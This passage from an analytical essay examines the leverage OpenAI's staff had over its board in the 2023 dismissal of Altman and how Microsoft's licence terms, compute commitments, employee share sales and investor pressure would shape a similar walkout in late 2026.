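| GPT-4's weights | Owned them | Could use and sell the model under licence |
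| Training code and data | Owned them | Stored them, with an unclear right to use them |
| Compute | Contracts with Microsoft | The machines |
| Research in progress | The written records | The people doing it |
| ChatGPT | The product, brand and subscribers | Only its own products |
| Business customers | Existing contracts | The ability to offer them the same models |

Microsoft's time to match would have been zero, because it could already run OpenAI's best released model. It would have needed time only to develop the next one. Patel and Nishball thought the team could resume almost at once if Microsoft was free to use the training code and data, and would lose four to six months if it wasn't. They expected a delay of more than a year if the team founded a startup instead.

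The estimate for a startup fits Anthropic's history, since its founders took 11 to 19 months to match GPT-3. The estimate of four to six months is harder to check. Meta's recruits took about nine months to produce a model at a company with plenty of chips, but they came from several labs and had to rebuild Meta's training methods. A team that had just built GPT-4 together might well have been faster. Patel and Nishball were guessing three days after the dismissal, before the trial made more of the contracts public.

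Some of OpenAI's most valuable work in 2023 was not yet in any product, including the early research that led to o1. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the board would have kept the records of that research but lost the people who believed in the method and knew what to try next.

The board did have some legal options. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restricted it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. The board could have argued that a Microsoft subsidiary staffed by OpenAI's researchers broke that term. It could also have declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, which under the contract would have cut Microsoft off from later models. But Microsoft would have kept GPT-4, few people would have believed the declaration, and OpenAI would have been in a dispute with the company that ran its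 computers.

### Could the board's company have carried on?

The directors had some good arguments for holding out. OpenAI owned the best model on the market and the best-known AI product in the world. Many signatories might have stayed once they had to choose, and the company could have hired replacements for those who left. Emmett Shear, the board's new interim chief executive, had said publicly that he wanted to slow AI progress a great deal, so a smaller OpenAI that sold GPT-4 and trained few new models might have suited him.

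The directors also owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. According to the staff letter, the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

The board even had a possible replacement team. Toner testified that the board discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Many of Anthropic's senior people had worked at OpenAI, so a merger would have solved the staffing problem much faster than hiring.

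Microsoft could probably have stopped a merger with Anthropic. GeekWire's documents show that its 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over OpenAI's major decisions, including any merger. During the talks over Altman's return, Nadella objected to one board candidate because of her ties to Google and to another because of his ties to Amazon. He probably would not have welcomed a merger with Anthropic, which Google and Amazon were both funding.

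Without Anthropic's staff, OpenAI's position looks very bad. Twenty-three people could not have kept ChatGPT running for long, let alone trained a successor. Most of Microsoft's investment came as credits for Microsoft's computing service, so OpenAI couldn't have spent them with another supplier. Patel and Nishball expected Microsoft to hold back any capacity it had not strictly promised. Worried business customers could have moved to Microsoft and used the same models.

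GPT-4 would not have stayed ahead for long either. Anthropic caught up with it 15 weeks after the staff letter, and by the following summer anyone could download a model of about the same quality. What remained of OpenAI might have survived on ChatGPT's name for a year or two, but probably not as a frontier lab.

Microsoft's offer also undermined the argument that letting OpenAI collapse could serve its mission. A board that thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous might have accepted its collapse if that had stopped the work. But Microsoft had promised to hire everyone, so the same people would have continued the same research at a company the nonprofit did not control. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors on how best to serve the mission, Luciano-Adams reports.

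### What Microsoft may use now

OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their agreement twice since then. The version of October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) summarised, draws a line between research methods and the models they produce:

| | What it includes | When Microsoft's rights end |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Model weights and design, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | 2032 |
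| "Research IP" | Confidential methods for developing models, and models meant only for research or internal use | 2030, or when an expert panel confirms AGI, if that is sooner |

Microsoft's right to the finished models lasts longer than its right to what a departing team would most want to use, including unreleased models. It could sell the finished models after a walkout, no matter who employed the staff. This division roughly separates what a company can keep running without its researchers from what the researchers know.

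OpenAI does not say in its summary which category training data and pre-training code fall into. Patel and Nishball found much the same gap in 2023, and Lockwood, a commentator on the deal, also calls the division unclear. If pre-training code counts as a confidential method, Microsoft can use it for now but may lose that right well before 2032.

The 2025 agreement also lets Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, which removes some of the legal leverage the board once had. But if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to do this before AGI is declared, the agreement limits how much compute it can use for its models. OpenAI said the limits are "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of October 2025, but did not publish a figure. If they were ten times larger, and training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, frontier models would reach them around spring 2027.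 A team that moved to Microsoft might therefore start quickly but reach the limit with its first or second large model.

In February 2026 OpenAI still described Microsoft's licence as exclusive. Since April, OpenAI has been able to license its models and products to others and sell its products through any cloud company, while Microsoft keeps its licence to them through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention research IP, so outsiders can't tell whether those rights also changed. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reports that both companies wanted more freedom to make deals with others.

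This gives OpenAI's board an option it lacked in 2023. If most of the staff left for Microsoft, the board could license the models to another large company, such as Amazon, in exchange for money and engineers to keep the service running. Microsoft could still sell the same models, but could no longer expect to be the only partner with a licence.

### A walkout in late 2026

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026). If 97% left, as the 2023 letter threatened, about 135 people would remain at the March size, or about 240 at the planned size. With help from AI agents, they could probably keep ChatGPT running for a while, but they would struggle to supervise the agents and choose what to train next.

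OpenAI would keep far more now than in 2023, but it would also have much larger spending commitments. Its revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September, and in November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. By July it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, about 13 years of revenue at the September rate. Microsoft can no longer deprive it of compute, because Amazon and others supply it too. Amazon has also promised to invest $50 billion in the company (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026).

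A new employer would find the staff's shares much harder to match now than in 2023. Microsoft considered spending an estimated $25 billion that year, which was 29% of OpenAI's valuation at the time. Each 1% of the company is now worth $12.5 billion, so the same sum would cover only 2%. Matching the staff's shares would almost certainly cost less than 29% of today's valuation, or about $363 billion, since Microsoft and the nonprofit together owned about 53% of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring, and outside investors held much of the rest.

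In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). 李 reports in *IPO前再套现* that staff and former staff sold about $7 billion more in August 2026. Someone with $30 million can afford to resign on principle. However, staff in the 2025 sale could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, so many newer employees still have most of their wealth in OpenAI shares. The company plans to list on the stock market in 2027, which gives these employees a strong reason to stay until then.

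The same money could also unite employees against the board. In 2023 they had a reason to support Altman because he could save the planned share sale. If, shortly before the listing, the board dismissed a chief executive whom investors trusted, thousands of employees would again have a financial reason to demand that it reverse the decision.

This time, departing staff would have no single obvious employer to join. Microsoft still has a licence and many chips, but it would have to find room for up to ten times as many people and accept the limit on compute. Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI have strong models, but none is known to have a licence to OpenAI's technology, so new arrivals would have to leave its secrets behind. A startup would face the same restriction and would also begin without chips.

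OpenAI's researchers would be short of compute almost anywhere else they went. Epoch AI's estimates imply that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 70% as much computing power for research alone as Anthropic had in total. A rival that hired them could match the compute they were used to only by taking most of it from its own projects.

The staff could scatter among several companies instead. In 2023, Nadella worried that they would go to Google or xAI or start their own firm. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court. OpenAI would lose about as much if its people scattered as if they left together, but the staff would lose their team. The studies of analysts and inventors suggest that most of the staff would then do worse work for some time. Employees who know this have less reason to carry out their threat to leave, and the directors have less reason to believe it.

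### How far the threat still limits the board

The board has changed, and its ties to Altman give it less reason to provoke the staff, so a clash is less likely. Altman proposed the first three directors of the board that took over after his return, and he now has a seat on it. In May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members, seven of whom also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, testified that it still controls the company with a stake of only 26%.

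If it did, OpenAI could probably hold out against a threat from its whole workforce for at least some months, whereas in 2023 the board could not hold out for a week. OpenAI has revenue, several suppliers of compute and the right to license its models to a rescuer. Thousands of employees would need to agree, and each would be risking shares that no new employer has offered to replace.

A threat from a few hundred leading researchers would be much harder to resist. Several rivals would gladly hire a few dozen each, so the researchers would not need one company to take them all. They could also start quickly, because California doesn't enforce noncompete clauses. These researchers direct a large share of the agents and choose the experiments, and models can't yet replace their judgement. OpenAI could therefore keep its weights, chips and most of its employees and still fall behind within a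 year.

Investors might also force the board to give way before anyone resigned. Alphabet's shares fell on the day Jeff Dean's departure became public, although Google's models recovered within months. OpenAI depends far more on new money than Google does, because it has promised to spend many times what it earns. A letter from its leading researchers might make investors postpone the next payment or the stock market listing. If it did, the directors would have to settle the dispute while they could still pay for the chips, even if they thought the company could manage without the people who signed.
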